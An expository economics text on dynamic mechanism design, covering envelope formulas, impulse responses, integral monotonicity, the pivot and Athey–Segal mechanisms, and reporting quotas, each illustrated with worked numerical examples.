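A seller provides a service to a buyer for three periods. In a period when the buyer's type is θ, quality *q* is worth (1 + θ)*q* to her and costs the seller *q*²/2, so the efficient quality is 1 + θ. Her first type, which she knows when she signs the contract, is uniform between 0 and 1. Each later type is half the previous one plus a new shock, uniform between 0 and 0.5. Neither side discounts the future, and the seller can commit.

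Suppose the contract makes honesty optimal, and compare a buyer whose first type is 0.8 with one whose first type is higher by a tiny amount *d*. The second buyer could imitate the first throughout and get the same qualities at the same prices. Each unit of quality would be worth *d* more to her in the first period, *d*/2 more in the second and *d*/4 more in the third, because half of her advantage survives each period. The contract must therefore leave her better off than the first buyer by at least that much. The reverse comparison gives an upper limit, and the two limits meet as *d* shrinks. If V(θ₀) is the expected payoff of a buyer with first type θ₀, then

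V′(θ₀) = E[ q₀ + ½q₁ + ¼q₂ | θ₀ ].

This is the envelope formula for the sale. Prices do not appear in it, so the seller's choice of qualities determines every buyer's payoff up to a constant. He sets the constant so that a buyer whose first type is 0 expects a payoff of 0.

The formula also shows what each unit of quality costs him in payoffs to other buyers. If he raises first-period quality for buyers with types near 0.8, he must leave more to everyone with a higher first type, and they make up a fifth of all buyers. Beyond its production cost, a unit of quality for the 0.8 buyer therefore costs him 0.2 in the first period, 0.1 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Subtracting these costs from the surplus gives what economists call virtual surplus, and the seller maximises it by choosing

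q_t = 1 + θ_t − (1 − θ₀)(½)ᵗ.

If the buyer's types over three periods are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the efficient qualities are 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. She gets 1.6, 1.6 and 1.55, so quality falls short by 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. Her first report still affects quality in later periods, but by less each time. If two buyers both have a type of 0.6 in the second period, the one who started at 0.8 gets a quality of 1.5 and the one who started at 0.3 gets 1.25.

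Pavan and colleagues also derive payments that go with the formula. In each period, the payment leaves the agent the rent she is due from then on, less the rent she expects from the next period onwards. In the sale, the seller can collect the same total in a simpler way. The buyer chooses a plan at the start and pays one fee, which covers the first period. Afterwards she can buy any quality at production cost plus a surcharge per unit. If the shocks are uniform, two of the plans look like this:

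| First type | First quality | Surcharge in period 2 | Surcharge in period 3 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.90 |

The 0.8 buyer expects a payoff of 1.37 from her own plan and 1.08 from the other. The 0.3 buyer expects 0.32 from her own plan and 0.03 from the other. Eső and Szentes had found the auction version of this scheme, in which bidders first buy one of several handicaps, sold at different prices, and then bid in an auction that applies them.

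The buyer also learns her shocks privately, but she earns no rent from them because she does not know them when she signs the contract. The seller charges her their expected value in advance through the fee, so he earns as much as he would if he could observe the shocks himself.

### How far a change in type travels

For a general process, Pavan and colleagues write the formula as

∂V_s/∂θ_s = E[ Σ I_{s,t} × ∂U/∂θ_t ], summed over all t ≥ s.

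*U* is the agent's total value from her allocations. I_{s,t} is the impulse response, the effect of a small change in her type in period *s* on her type in period *t*. To compute it, one writes the later type as a function of the earlier type and independent shocks, then changes the earlier type while holding the shocks fixed. If types follow a Markov process with distribution function F(θ_t | θ_{t−1}) and density *f*, the response over one period is

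−(∂F/∂θ_{t−1}) / f,

and the response over several periods is the product of the one-period responses. In the sale it is ½, then ¼.

Baron and Besanko called the two-period impulse response a measure of how informative the first type is about the second. Pavan and colleagues prefer the term "impulse response" because a type can predict the next one poorly and still have a large effect on it. For example, if tomorrow's type is today's plus normally distributed noise, the response is 1 however large the noise is.

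Responses can also be negative, as in one of Courty and Li's cases, where the traveller's first type describes how uncertain her plans are. Suppose her later type is ½ + θ₀(ε − ½), with ε uniform between 0 and 1 and θ₀ uniform between ½ and 1. A higher θ₀ then raises her later type when ε is above ½ and lowers it when ε is below ½. With the same costs and values as in the sale, a traveller with a first type of 0.8 gets 0.05 less than the efficient quality if her later type is 0.7, but 0.05 more if it is 0.3. A traveller with more uncertain plans would value that extra quality less at the same low ε, so providing it helps the seller by making the contract less tempting to her.

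### Confidential reports and honest opponents

With several agents, the seller also has to consider what each one believes about the rest. In Pavan and colleagues' model, every agent reports her type confidentially in each period and sees only her own allocation. Her strategy is on-path truthful if she reports honestly whenever she has been honest so far. It may prescribe anything after a lie. Her beliefs must meet two conditions:

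- They do not depend on her own true types, only on what she has reported and received.
- They assign probability one to the other agents having been honest.

A mechanism is perfect Bayesian incentive compatible if it has an equilibrium in which agents report truthfully on path and hold beliefs that meet these conditions and follow Bayes' rule where it applies. Each strategy must be optimal at every information set, including those that follow a lie.

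The first condition resembles Fudenberg and Tirole's requirement that players' types be treated as independent. It is reasonable because the model assumes that an agent's true types carry no information about the other agents beyond what her reports and allocations reveal. The model has to impose the second condition because, when types are continuous, every particular history has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not imply it.

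These conditions rule out a threat like the inspector's fine, which depended on his suspecting sabotage. An agent who receives a strange allocation attributes it to unusual types and never to a lie. When the contract that maximises virtual surplus is incentive compatible, these requirements on off-path play do not reduce what the principal can earn, because the rent formula for the first period holds in any Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which agents are honest.

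### When the payoff from a lie jumps

The usual proof of an envelope formula fixes a plan of reports and requires its payoff to vary smoothly with the agent's true type. Pavan and colleagues show that this smoothness can fail when types are perfectly correlated across periods. In one example, a seller will deliver one item in the second period. The buyer's value for the item is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and stays the same in both periods, and she reports it once in each period. If the two reports match and are at least ½, she gets the item for ½. Otherwise she gets nothing and pays nothing.

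At the outset, no plan gives the buyer more than honesty does. But a buyer who reports 0.8 and then tells the truth gains 0.3 if her value is 0.8, and nothing if it is 0.79 or 0.81, because then her reports do not match.

Pavan and colleagues avoid the jump by considering an agent who misreports her first type but then reports her shocks honestly, and the mechanism computes her later types from these reports. The example has no shocks, so a buyer with value θ who reports 0.8 gets the item for ½. Her payoff is θ − ½, which changes smoothly with θ. Incentive compatibility also requires that deviations of this kind be unprofitable, and this requirement is enough to derive the formula.

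In the example, a buyer who values the item at 0.7 but has reported 0.8 does best to repeat the lie. The seller can remove any reason to lie again by selling for ½ to anyone whose second report is at least ½, whatever the first report was. This rule differs from the original only after reports that no honest buyer makes, so it doesn't affect honest buyers.

### Why truth after truth implies truth after a lie

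The envelope formula deals with small lies. To rule out large ones, the principal has to know what an agent will do after telling one. Pavan and colleagues work this out for Markov environments, in which the odds of later types and the agent's payoff in each period depend on her current type but not on her earlier ones. Allocations may also affect how types evolve.

Suppose a buyer in the three-period sale reported a first type of 0.3 when it was really 0.8, and her second type is 0.6. Another buyer truthfully reported 0.3 and now also has a type of 0.6. Both face the same surcharges, get the same value from each unit of quality, and have the same odds of each third-period type. If the honest buyer's best choice is the quality meant for 0.6, then so is the liar's. In general, an agent's incentives depend on her current type and past reports, not on her past types, so if reporting truthfully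 is optimal for agents who have always told the truth, it is also optimal for those who have lied. Former liars reported truthfully for the same reason in the insurance contracts with persistent incomes.

The principal must still write terms for combinations of reports that honest agents never make. An honest buyer whose first type is 0.3 cannot have a second type above 0.65, but a buyer whose first type is 0.8 and who reported 0.3 may have a second type of 0.9. The plan must include terms under which she would report that second type truthfully. With a surcharge of 0.35, she buys a quality of 1.55, which no honest buyer on that plan does.

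An agent who has lied returns to truthful reporting in the next period, so the principal only has to check one-shot deviations at each history. An infinite horizon requires a separate proof, because the standard continuity argument does not apply when payments may be unbounded. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) show in *Supplement to “Dynamic Mechanism Design”* that the payments they construct have an upper bound that rules out large gains from the distant future, so the one-shot deviation principle still holds.

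### When an old type still matters

The conclusion can fail if an earlier type affects later payoffs directly. Pavan and colleagues use an example in which a buyer has one of two possible types in each period, and the value of an item in the second period is the product of the buyer's first- and second-period types. Let the possible types be 0.5 and 0.8. The item is then worth 0.64 to a buyer who has the high type twice, 0.40 to one who has it once, and 0.25 to one who never has it. The seller wants to sell for 0.50 only to buyers who have the high type twice.

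An honest buyer who reported a high first type and now has a high second type should report it and buy. A buyer who falsely reported a high first type may also have a high second type, but the item is worth only 0.40 to her. She would lose 0.10 by telling the truth, so she reports a low type. The two buyers made the same first report and have the same current type, yet their best reports differ. No mechanism in which buyers report only their current type can implement the seller's rule and make truth optimal for both.

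Checking single lies can then give the wrong answer. Suppose the seller also pays 0.02 to anyone who reports a high first type, and a high second type has a probability of one half. If a buyer with a low first type lies about it and then tells the truth, she gets 0.02 − ½ × 0.10 = −0.03, so the lie appears unprofitable. But she keeps the 0.02 if she also reports a low second type, whatever her true second type is.

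The principal could ask for the whole history of types in every period, as Townsend did, but this makes the reports more complicated. Sometimes a summary of the past is enough. For example, when a bidder learns about an item from a series of noisy signals, her current estimate of its value is Markov under standard assumptions, even though the signals are not, and her payoff depends on the signals only through that estimate.

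Treating the shocks as the agent's types does not solve the problem. In the sale, a buyer who overstated her first type by 0.2 would want to understate the next shock by 0.1, so that the seller computes her true second type. A Markov environment can therefore stop being Markov when agents report shocks instead of types. Pavan and colleagues use shocks to derive the envelope formula but return to types to test whether an agent could gain from large lies.

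### Integral monotonicity

Fix a history of honest reports and an agent with type θ who considers reporting θ̂ and being honest afterwards. Let D(r) be the slope of the honest payoff at type *r*, as given by the envelope formula, and let D^θ̂(r) be the corresponding slope for an agent of type *r* who reports θ̂ now. In a Markov environment that meets their technical conditions, Pavan and colleagues prove that a principal can make an allocation rule incentive compatible if and only if, for suitable beliefs and at every such history,

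∫ [ D(r) − D^θ̂(r) ] dr ≥ 0, integrated from θ̂ to θ,

for every θ and θ̂. They call this integral monotonicity. To see where it comes from, consider what the agent loses by reporting θ̂. If her type is θ̂, the report is true and she loses nothing. As her type moves away from θ̂, her loss changes at the rate D(r) − D^θ̂(r), so the integral is her total loss. Honesty is optimal if this loss is never negative.

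In the sale, suppose a buyer whose first type is 0.8 considers the plan for 0.3. The slope D(r) is the sum of the qualities she expects, weighted by 1, ½ and ¼. At *r* = 0.8 it is about 2.76 if she is honest and 1.60 if she takes the plan for 0.3. The difference between the two slopes is 2.3125(r − 0.3), which integrates to 0.29 from 0.3 to 0.8. This equals the difference between her payoffs, which are 1.37 if she is honest and 1.08 if she takes the plan for 0.3.

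In a single-period sale of one good, this condition usually reduces to the requirement that higher types get more. Over several periods, one report affects many allocations, some of which may rise while others fall. Because the integral can be hard to compute, Pavan and colleagues offer four tests that are sufficient but not necessary. Each is stricter than the one before:

- **Single crossing:** D(r) is at least D^θ̂(r) for types above the report and at most D^θ̂(r) for types below it.
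- **Average monotonicity:** a higher report never lowers D^θ̂(r). In the sale, this means that it never lowers the weighted sum of expected qualities.
- **Ex post monotonicity:** a higher report never lowers the weighted sum along any sequence of later types, and allocations do not affect how types evolve.
- **Strong monotonicity:** a higher report never lowers the allocation in any period. Higher types must also value increases more and make higher future types more likely.

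The sale passes the strictest test because quality rises with the first and current reports and does not depend on those in between. The sale would fail this test if persistence rose with the type. Suppose each type is 0.2θ + 0.2θ² plus a shock, where θ is the previous type, and the first type is 0.5. Raising the second report from 0.5 to 0.6 increases second-period quality by 0.1 but lowers third-period quality by 0.008, because the first type now has a larger effect on the third. The weighted sum of qualities still rises, so the rule is ex post monotone and the seller can implement it.

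Average monotonicity is needed for what Pavan and colleagues call bandit auctions. A seller auctions an item in every period to bidders who revise their values only after winning, such as advertisers who learn what a click is worth. A higher bid makes a bidder win sooner on average, but along some paths it reduces her later wins, because she discovers that the item is worth little to her. In the optimal auction, each bidder's first report sets a handicap, which is permanent because the impulse response is 1 in every period. If first values are uniform between 0 and 1, the seller subtracts 0.2 from the value of a bidder who started at 0.8 and 0.7 from that of one who started at 0.3.

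When there are several agents, ex post monotonicity also lets the principal set payments that keep each agent honest even if agents observe one another's types, provided the others are honest too. The principal can then publish every report, and agents' beliefs about the past no longer matter.

### Lies that skip a type

Researchers usually maximise virtual surplus, which accounts only for small lies, and then test whether honesty is optimal under the resulting contract. Pavan and colleagues acknowledge that the contract often fails this test. Suppose that the buyer's type in a two-period sale usually stays the same but is occasionally redrawn at random. The impulse response is 1 if the type has not changed and 0 if it has. After a first type of 0.8, the calculation therefore assigns a quality of 1.6 to a second type of 0.8, but 1.79 to a second type of 0.79. Honesty cannot be optimal in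 the last period if quality falls as the type rises.

Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, examined how common such failures are. In their model, a seller faces a buyer with finitely many possible types, and the first-order approach accounts only for the buyer's temptation to claim the next type down. With two types, that is the only way to understate one's type, and Marco Battaglini had shown in 2005 that the approach works in that case. With three types, a high-type buyer can also skip the middle type and claim to be the low type.

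Suppose that quality *q* costs q²/2 to produce and is worth 3*q* to a high buyer, 2*q* to a middle buyer and *q* to a low buyer. In the first of two periods, 15 per cent of buyers are high, 15 per cent are middle and 70 per cent are low. A buyer keeps her type in the second period with probability 0.8 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.1. There is no discounting. Under the contract that the first-order approach produces, a high buyer expects a payoff of 2.80 whether she is honest or claims to be middle, but 2.98 if she claims to be low and then tells the truth in the second period.

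The problem is the second-period terms for a buyer who reports low and then middle. The first-order approach leaves this buyer's quality at the efficient level of 2, because lowering it would not deter a middle buyer from claiming to be low at the start. Lower quality for middle buyers reduces the payoff of high buyers, who could pose as middle, but middle and low buyers are equally likely to become high. A buyer who reports middle twice gets a quality of only 1.125, because a high buyer who first claims to be middle will probably still be high in the second period. The high buyer can therefore get better second-period terms by first claiming to be low.

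Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Supplement to “Optimal dynamic contracting”*, solve the two-period model with all the constraints. Their formulas give the following qualities for this example:

| Buyer | First-order approach | All constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Middle in period 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Low in period 1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Middle in both periods | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Low, then middle | 2.00 | 1.90 |

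The principal makes the low report less attractive and the middle report more attractive, until the high buyer no longer gains by reporting low. When there are very few middle buyers, the principal instead gives middle and low buyers the same quality.

Battaglini and Lamba prove that with more than two types, the first-order approach fails for almost every Markov process if the parties interact frequently enough. It also fails if types are persistent enough and the future matters enough. The required persistence can be modest. In an example with three equally likely initial types, ten periods and a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer of the highest type gains by skipping the middle type and reporting the lowest once the probability of keeping one's type exceeds about 0.64. Incomes in American data are far more persistent than that, so studies of taxation that rely on the approach are especially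 at risk of this failure.

The first-order approach works when types never change. A change of type then has probability zero, so the principal can choose any quality for it without reducing expected profit, including one that deters lies. If changes are possible, however rare, the first-order approach also determines those qualities, and it may set them at levels that make a lie profitable.

Applied economists often check for larger lies numerically, but can rarely check all of them. Battaglini and Lamba suggest searching only among contracts that pass the strong monotonicity test. Such a contract is always incentive compatible, and its average profit approaches the best possible as the parties become very patient or types very persistent.

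### Changing the best contract slightly

One can also learn about the optimal contract without solving for it. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Screening* (Garrett, Pavan and Toikka, 2018) starts from the unknown optimal mechanism and changes it without violating any constraint. The change cannot raise the principal's profit, and this limits what the optimum can look like.

In the sale, suppose the seller adds a small amount *k* to quality in period *t*, whatever the buyer has reported. This doesn't change any buyer's incentive to lie, because every buyer gets the extra quality. The seller can raise the fee by what the extra quality is worth to a buyer with a first type of 0. A buyer with first type θ₀ keeps k(½)ᵗθ₀, which averages ½k(½)ᵗ across buyers. At the optimum, this average must equal the average gain in surplus, so the average shortfall in quality must be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in successive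 periods. The argument does not assume that only small lies matter.

Garrett and colleagues use such changes to prove that, for any discount factor, the average gap between the marginal benefit and marginal cost of quantity vanishes over time if the agent's first type eventually carries no information about her current one. Individual allocations may still be inefficient, because excessive quantities after some histories could offset shortfalls after others.

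To rule this out, Garrett and colleagues mix the optimal allocation with the efficient one and gradually increase the weight on the efficient one. Switching suddenly to the efficient allocation at a late date could destroy the incentives that earlier reports depend on. The gradual change preserves those incentives but leaves the agent more rent in the early periods. They therefore prove that allocations become efficient only when the parties are patient enough or types are not too persistent. Battaglini and Lamba also found convergence to efficiency, but only among monotone contracts. A monotone contract may earn almost the maximum profit and still differ from the optimal contract in the distant future.

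### When the principal cannot take a deposit

The seller in the three-period sale collects most of his revenue in advance, and the buyer recovers her fee through later purchases. Pavan and colleagues also rely on advance payment when they ignore the risk that an agent will quit midway, because the principal can demand a deposit so large that the agent would never want to forfeit it by quitting. He cannot do this if she has no money or if the law forbids him to charge her.

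*Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026) requires every payment to the agent to be at least zero, a condition known as limited liability. A worker privately learns her cost of working each day, and the principal can see whether she works. Her costs are independent over time. Without limited liability, the principal could take a deposit, and his problem would be trivial. If costs were spread evenly from $0 to $10, he could take $100 in advance, pay her $5 a day, and return the $100 only if she never missed a day. She would then work even on a day when her cost was $10.

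Without a deposit, the worker must be willing to continue after every history, so the principal faces a participation constraint in each period. He also cannot assume, as the seller did when setting his fee, that the least favourable type in the first period gets nothing. But because costs are independent, a worker who has lied still does best to report truthfully afterwards, which simplifies one part of the problem.

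The principal can create a deposit out of wages he already owes. In Liu's three-period example, costs are uniform between 1 and 2 and each day of work is worth 2 to the principal. If he offers the best single-day wage of 1.5 every day, she works half the time and he earns 0.75 in total. The optimal scheme pays only at the end:

| Days worked | Payment |
|---|---|
| All three | 4.82 |
| Second and third | 2.76 |
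| Third only | 1.14 |
| Any other pattern | 0 |

The worker starts on the first day if her cost is below about 1.78. If she has not yet started, the cutoff falls to about 1.25 on the second day and 1.14 on the third. Once she has started, she never stops. For example, if she worked on the first day and draws the highest cost, 2, on the second, finishing will cost her 2 that day and 1.5 on average the next, but quitting would forfeit 4.82.

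This scheme earns the principal 1.01, while he could earn 1.50 by taking a deposit before the agent learned her first cost. Work is worth at least its cost every day, so total surplus is lost only when she starts late. Liu proves that some version of this pattern, with uninterrupted work in a final stage, is optimal among deterministic schemes for any distribution of costs in the model. Ride-hailing companies use similar rules when they pay drivers a bonus for accepting several trips in a row.

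## What agents and principals learn from past reports, 2007 to 2025

In the model of Pavan and colleagues, each agent sees only her own allocations. Many real mechanisms reveal more. Bidders see who won the last auction, and a buyer can often infer a supplier's production costs from the size of a delivery. As the record grows, an agent can use what she has learned about the others to judge when lying would benefit her. The principal can use the record too, because an agent who has reported bad luck every month for ten years is probably lying.

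Research on agents who learn about each other mostly concerns a principal who wants to maximize total surplus rather than profit. It assumes, as in the sales and auctions above, that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, designed payments under which an agent gains nothing from knowing the others' types. In each period everyone reports her current type, the principal takes the decision that maximises total expected surplus, and each agent pays for what her presence costs the others. Let x* be the efficient decision, and let y be the decision that would be efficient if agent *i* were not there. She pays

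pᵢ = [ S₋ᵢ(y) − S₋ᵢ(x*) ] + δ [ W₋ᵢ(y) − W₋ᵢ(x*) ].

S₋ᵢ is what the other agents get this period. W₋ᵢ is the most they could expect from the next period onwards without her, given today's decision, and δ is the discount factor.

A two-period example adapted from Bergemann and Välimäki's later survey shows how this works. A government can award a licence this year or next, and the winner can use it only in the year of the award. The licence is worth $4 million to an established firm. To a start-up, it will be worth either $10 million or nothing, with equal probability, and next year the start-up will learn which. Awarding the licence now yields at most $5 million, the start-up's expected value. If δ is 0.9, waiting yields 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 4) = $6.3 million, so the government waits.

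Both bidders pay this year, although neither gets anything. Without the firm, the start-up would have got its $5 million at once. The delay reduces that to $4.5 million, so the firm pays $0.5 million. By the same reasoning, the start-up pays $0.4 million. If the start-up's value is high next year, it wins and pays $4 million, the value the firm forgoes. Otherwise the firm wins and pays nothing.

The start-up's expected profit is therefore −0.4 + 0.9 × ½ × (10 − 4) = $2.3 million, which equals the $6.3 million of surplus with the start-up minus the $4 million without it. If the start-up exaggerates by claiming an 80 per cent chance of the high value, the government awards it the licence immediately for $4 million, and the start-up's expected profit falls to $1 million.

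The general argument for honesty has the same form. If everyone is honest from now on, an agent's payoff is the total surplus minus what the others could have had without her. Her reports cannot change the amount subtracted, so she does best by maximizing total surplus, which honest reports do. This remains true even if she knows every other agent's current type. Bergemann and Välimäki call this property periodic ex post incentive compatibility. It is "periodic" because she may still regret a report when she receives new information later. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because the argument requires her to expect the others to be honest.

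The payments can be much smaller than in a single auction. Suppose three people each need a machine for one period, and their tasks are worth 10, 6 and 2. In a single auction for one slot, the highest bidder would pay 6. Here she pays only 0.78 when δ is 0.9, because she only makes the others wait, which costs them 0.1 × (6 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.78.

These results hold for any discount factor and after every history, including histories that honest agents would never produce. The principal also needs little commitment power. The plan that maximises surplus from today onwards is still the best plan tomorrow, so he only has to commit to the current period's payments. The insurer in Phelan's model, by contrast, regrets his terms as soon as he hears the report.

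### Lies that depend on what an agent has learned

The government in the licence example keeps the money it collects, but a group of partners with no outsider to pay would want the payments to add up to zero. In a single period, a method due to Kenneth Arrow and to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet achieves this. Each agent receives the payoff that the others can expect given her report. This payment depends only on her own report, so the others can fund it but can't influence it.

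In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) extended this idea to many periods. A two-period trade, modelled on theirs, shows why the original payments fail. A seller can produce *x* units in a period at a cost of ½*cx*², where *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Only she knows *c*, which never changes. Each unit is worth 4 to the buyer in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 3 or 4 in the second. The buyer privately learns the second value between the periods. The efficient quantity in each period is the buyer's value divided by *c*.

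Under the original method, the buyer pays the seller's average cost of meeting his second-period report, which is 3.375 if he reports 3 and 6 if he reports 4. The higher report therefore costs him 2.625 more. If he didn't know *c*, he would expect it to bring him 0.75 more units. He would be honest in both cases, because those units would be worth more than the extra payment if his value were 4 (they would be worth 3) but less if it were 3 (they would be worth 2.25).

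But the buyer does know *c*, because the seller delivered 4 units in the first period if *c* was 1 and 2 units if it was 2. The principal can keep reports confidential but can't hide the delivery from the buyer.

| Reporting 4 instead of 3 | If *c* is 1 | If *c* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra units | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth to a buyer whose value is 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Worth to a buyer whose value is 4 | 4 | 2 |
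| Extra charge, original method | 2.625 | 2.625 |
| Extra charge, Athey and Segal | 3.5 | 1.75 |

Under the original method, a buyer with a value of 3 gains 0.375 by overstating it when the seller's cost is low, and a buyer with a value of 4 gains 0.625 by understating it when the seller's cost is high. Neither lie would be profitable on average across the two kinds of seller, but the buyer can lie only when facing the kind that makes it profitable.

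One could instead charge the buyer the seller's cost, calculated from the *c* she reported. He would then be honest whatever he had learned. But this money goes to the seller, so her report would affect how much she receives. A seller whose *c* is 2 would gain about 0.30 by claiming it was 1.75, since a lower *c* means larger orders and larger reimbursements.

Athey and Segal's solution is to pay for changes in expectations. Whenever agent *i* reports, she receives

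γᵢ = E[ others' payoffs | her new report and all previous reports ] − E[ others' payoffs | all previous reports ],

where the payoffs run from the current period onwards and leave out the payments themselves. The other agents share the bill equally. If *c* is 1, the seller expects the second period to cost her 6.25. A report of 4 raises this to 8, so the buyer pays her 1.75. A report of 3 lowers it to 4.5, so she pays him 1.75. If *c* is 2, the payments are half as large.

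The buyer's charge now depends on everything he could have inferred from the first delivery. In the last two columns of the table, the extra charge is always between what the higher report is worth to a buyer with a value of 3 and what it is worth to one with a value of 4, so he reports honestly in both cases. The seller cannot profit from influencing the payment either. As long as the buyer is honest, his report is as likely to be good news for her as bad, and her expected payment from him is zero whatever she reported earlier.

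### Balancing the budget or keeping everyone in

In the pivot mechanism, each agent's expected payoff from any point onwards is what she adds to total surplus. This is never negative in Bergemann and Välimäki's model, so she is always willing to stay. But the budget does not balance. In the licence example, the government makes a profit. In the buyer and seller example, trade creates a surplus only if both take part, so each would have to receive all of it. If *c* is 1, that surplus is 14.25, and the principal would have to contribute another 14.25.

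Athey and Segal's payments always add up to zero, but some agents may want to leave. In the first period, a seller who reports that *c* is 2 lowers the buyer's expected benefits by 7.125 and has to pay him that much. Production costs her another 7.125 on average, so she expects to lose 14.25. The buyer could afford to pay her 14.25 at the outset, but once she had the money, she would do better to leave before the second period, which she expects to cost her 3.125. Better timing of such fees sometimes solves the problem, but Bergemann and Välimäki point out that no general solution can exist, because it would contradict a theorem by Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. They proved that efficient trade, a balanced budget and voluntary participation are often incompatible even in a single period. Athey and Segal did find that agents stay voluntarily if they are patient and their types keep changing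 so that today's type eventually stops mattering.

Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, raised a more basic objection. With three or more agents, the honest equilibrium can depend on a delicate belief. In his example, a group will eventually approve or reject a project that benefits Blue and Red and harms Green. It should approve only if Blue and Red both turn out to have high values. Until then, each of them reports in every round how likely a high value is. Under Athey and Segal's formula, Blue receives

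2 × (Red's last report) × (Blue's last report − Blue's new report).

Blue is in effect buying and selling probability at a price set by Red's last report. If that report was 0, Blue can raise her own report to 1 for free. If Red does the same in that round, each of them can drop back to 0 in the next round and collect 2. By alternating between 1 and 0 together, they take money from everyone else in every second round. They don't need to arrange this in advance, because once one of them starts, the other gains by joining in.

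Honesty is nevertheless a PBE, because each agent believes that the other's latest report is the best forecast of the next one. Csóka argues that the result depends entirely on this belief. If there is even a tiny chance that Blue expects something slightly different, the two agents alternate between high and low reports in every PBE. This objection seems serious for large groups, where Blue and Red bear little of the cost of each other's payments. It does not apply to the buyer and seller, because with two agents one side's gain is the other's loss.

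### Quotas on what an agent may claim

The principal can also use the record himself, sometimes without any payments. Suppose an employee shares a machine with the rest of a company. Each day the machine is worth either 3 or 1 to him, with equal probability and independently of other days. Lending it to him costs the company 2, so he should have it only on days when it is worth 3. If the company simply asks him what it is worth, he will say 3 every day.

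Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proposed a quota in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. Over *K* days, the employee must report 3 on exactly half the days and 1 on the other half, to match the known odds. He can still lie, but if he reports 3 on a day when the machine is worth 1, he must report 1 on some other day. If he gives up a day worth 3 for a day worth 1, he loses 2. A patient employee therefore reports honestly until one of his two allowances runs out.

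The quota forces some lies, because few employees will have exactly *K*/2 good days. These mistakes become rarer as *K* grows:

| Days covered by the quota | Days with the wrong decision | Average surplus per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.496 |

The average surplus would be 0.5 if the company always knew his value, and zero without the quota, whether the company always lent him the machine or never did. The share of mistakes falls in proportion to 1/√*K*, and Jackson and Sonnenschein derive a bound of the same order for their general model. For bargaining problems, *A note on linked bargaining* shows that the loss shrinks exponentially with a slightly richer set of messages.

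Their theorem covers any number of agents and any rule that is Pareto efficient before the agents learn their types. Efficiency gives agents a reason to report honestly. If an agent could gain by swapping her reports between two problems, the other agents would still face the same mix of reports, so they would lose nothing on average. The principal could then have built the swap into the rule and made her better off without hurting anyone else, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

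An agent who is as honest as the quota allows also gets close to her intended payoff whatever the others do. Every equilibrium must therefore give each agent nearly that payoff, which answers Townsend's worry about dishonest equilibria. With three or more agents, this result requires the mechanism to check whether some agents' reports line up suspiciously with another's and, if so, replace them with random ones. Townsend had used a quota of this kind in 1982, when he limited how often an insured agent could claim a low income. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original definition of "approximately truthful" was too strict. The theorem holds under a looser definition, and the fraction of lies still goes to zero.

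Quotas work less well on impatient agents. With a quota covering two days, an employee who values the machine at 1 today can take it now or save his claim for tomorrow, when it will be worth 2 on average. He saves it only if his discount factor is at least ½. With a quota covering a hundred days, a claim saved on the first day typically makes a difference only after about ninety days, and even a discount factor of 0.99 is too low to keep him honest on the first day. For this reason, in Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for decisions spread over time, one first chooses *K* large enough for the desired accuracy, and the patience required then depends on *K*.

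The agent's type must also keep changing. *Prior-free dynamic allocation* (2022) notes that efficient mechanisms without payments rely on an ergodic state, one whose long-run frequencies do not depend on where it started. If the machine were worth 3 to one employee forever and 1 to another forever, a quota would force both to lie half the time.

A run of bad luck can make an agent want to leave. A seller who must sell hundreds of objects at prices based on her quota may find that nearly all of them are worth more to her than usual. Jackson and Sonnenschein let agents withdraw after seeing the results, but only from all the decisions at once. With many decisions, such bad luck becomes very unlikely, so the outcome still approaches the efficient one.

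### Lies that leave no trace in the statistics

Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, a paper first circulated in 2025, characterise what a principal can achieve by watching the frequency of reports forever. In their model a single agent draws a new type each period from a known distribution *f*. Let σ(θ′ | θ) be the probability that she reports θ′ when her type is θ. Her lies are an undetectable deviation if

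Σ f(θ) σ(θ′ | θ) = f(θ′) for every θ′, where the sum runs over all true types θ.

A deviation is undetectable if every type appears in the agent's reports as often as it would if she were honest. The principal can deter any other pattern of lying by responding when the frequencies are wrong. An allocation therefore only has to ensure that no undetectable deviation raises the agent's payoff averaged over all her types, whereas ordinary incentive compatibility requires honesty to be best for each type separately.

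Doval and Smolin illustrate the difference with an example from Ball and Kattwinkel. An agent values a good at θ₁ or at a higher amount θ₂, with equal odds, and the principal wants to give it only to θ₂. With the employee's values of 1 and 3, this is the same rule that the company wanted for its machine. It is not incentive compatible, since an agent with a value of 1 gets 1 by claiming 3 and nothing by being honest. But if she makes that claim a fraction *a* of the time, she must deny having a value of 3 equally often. Her average payoff is then

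½ × (1 − a) × 3 + ½ × a × 1 = 1.5 − a,

so she does best with *a* equal to zero. The opposite rule, which gives the good only to an agent with a value of 1, fails even the weaker test. She would get 0.5 on average by being honest and 1.5 by always reporting the other value, and her reports would look perfectly normal.

To use the weaker condition, Doval and Smolin divide time into blocks of random length. The mechanism first follows the agent's reports. If their frequencies are wrong, it then generates its own reports until the expected frequencies over the block are correct. The mechanism therefore treats an agent who has claimed too many high values as a low type in some later periods, whatever she reports.

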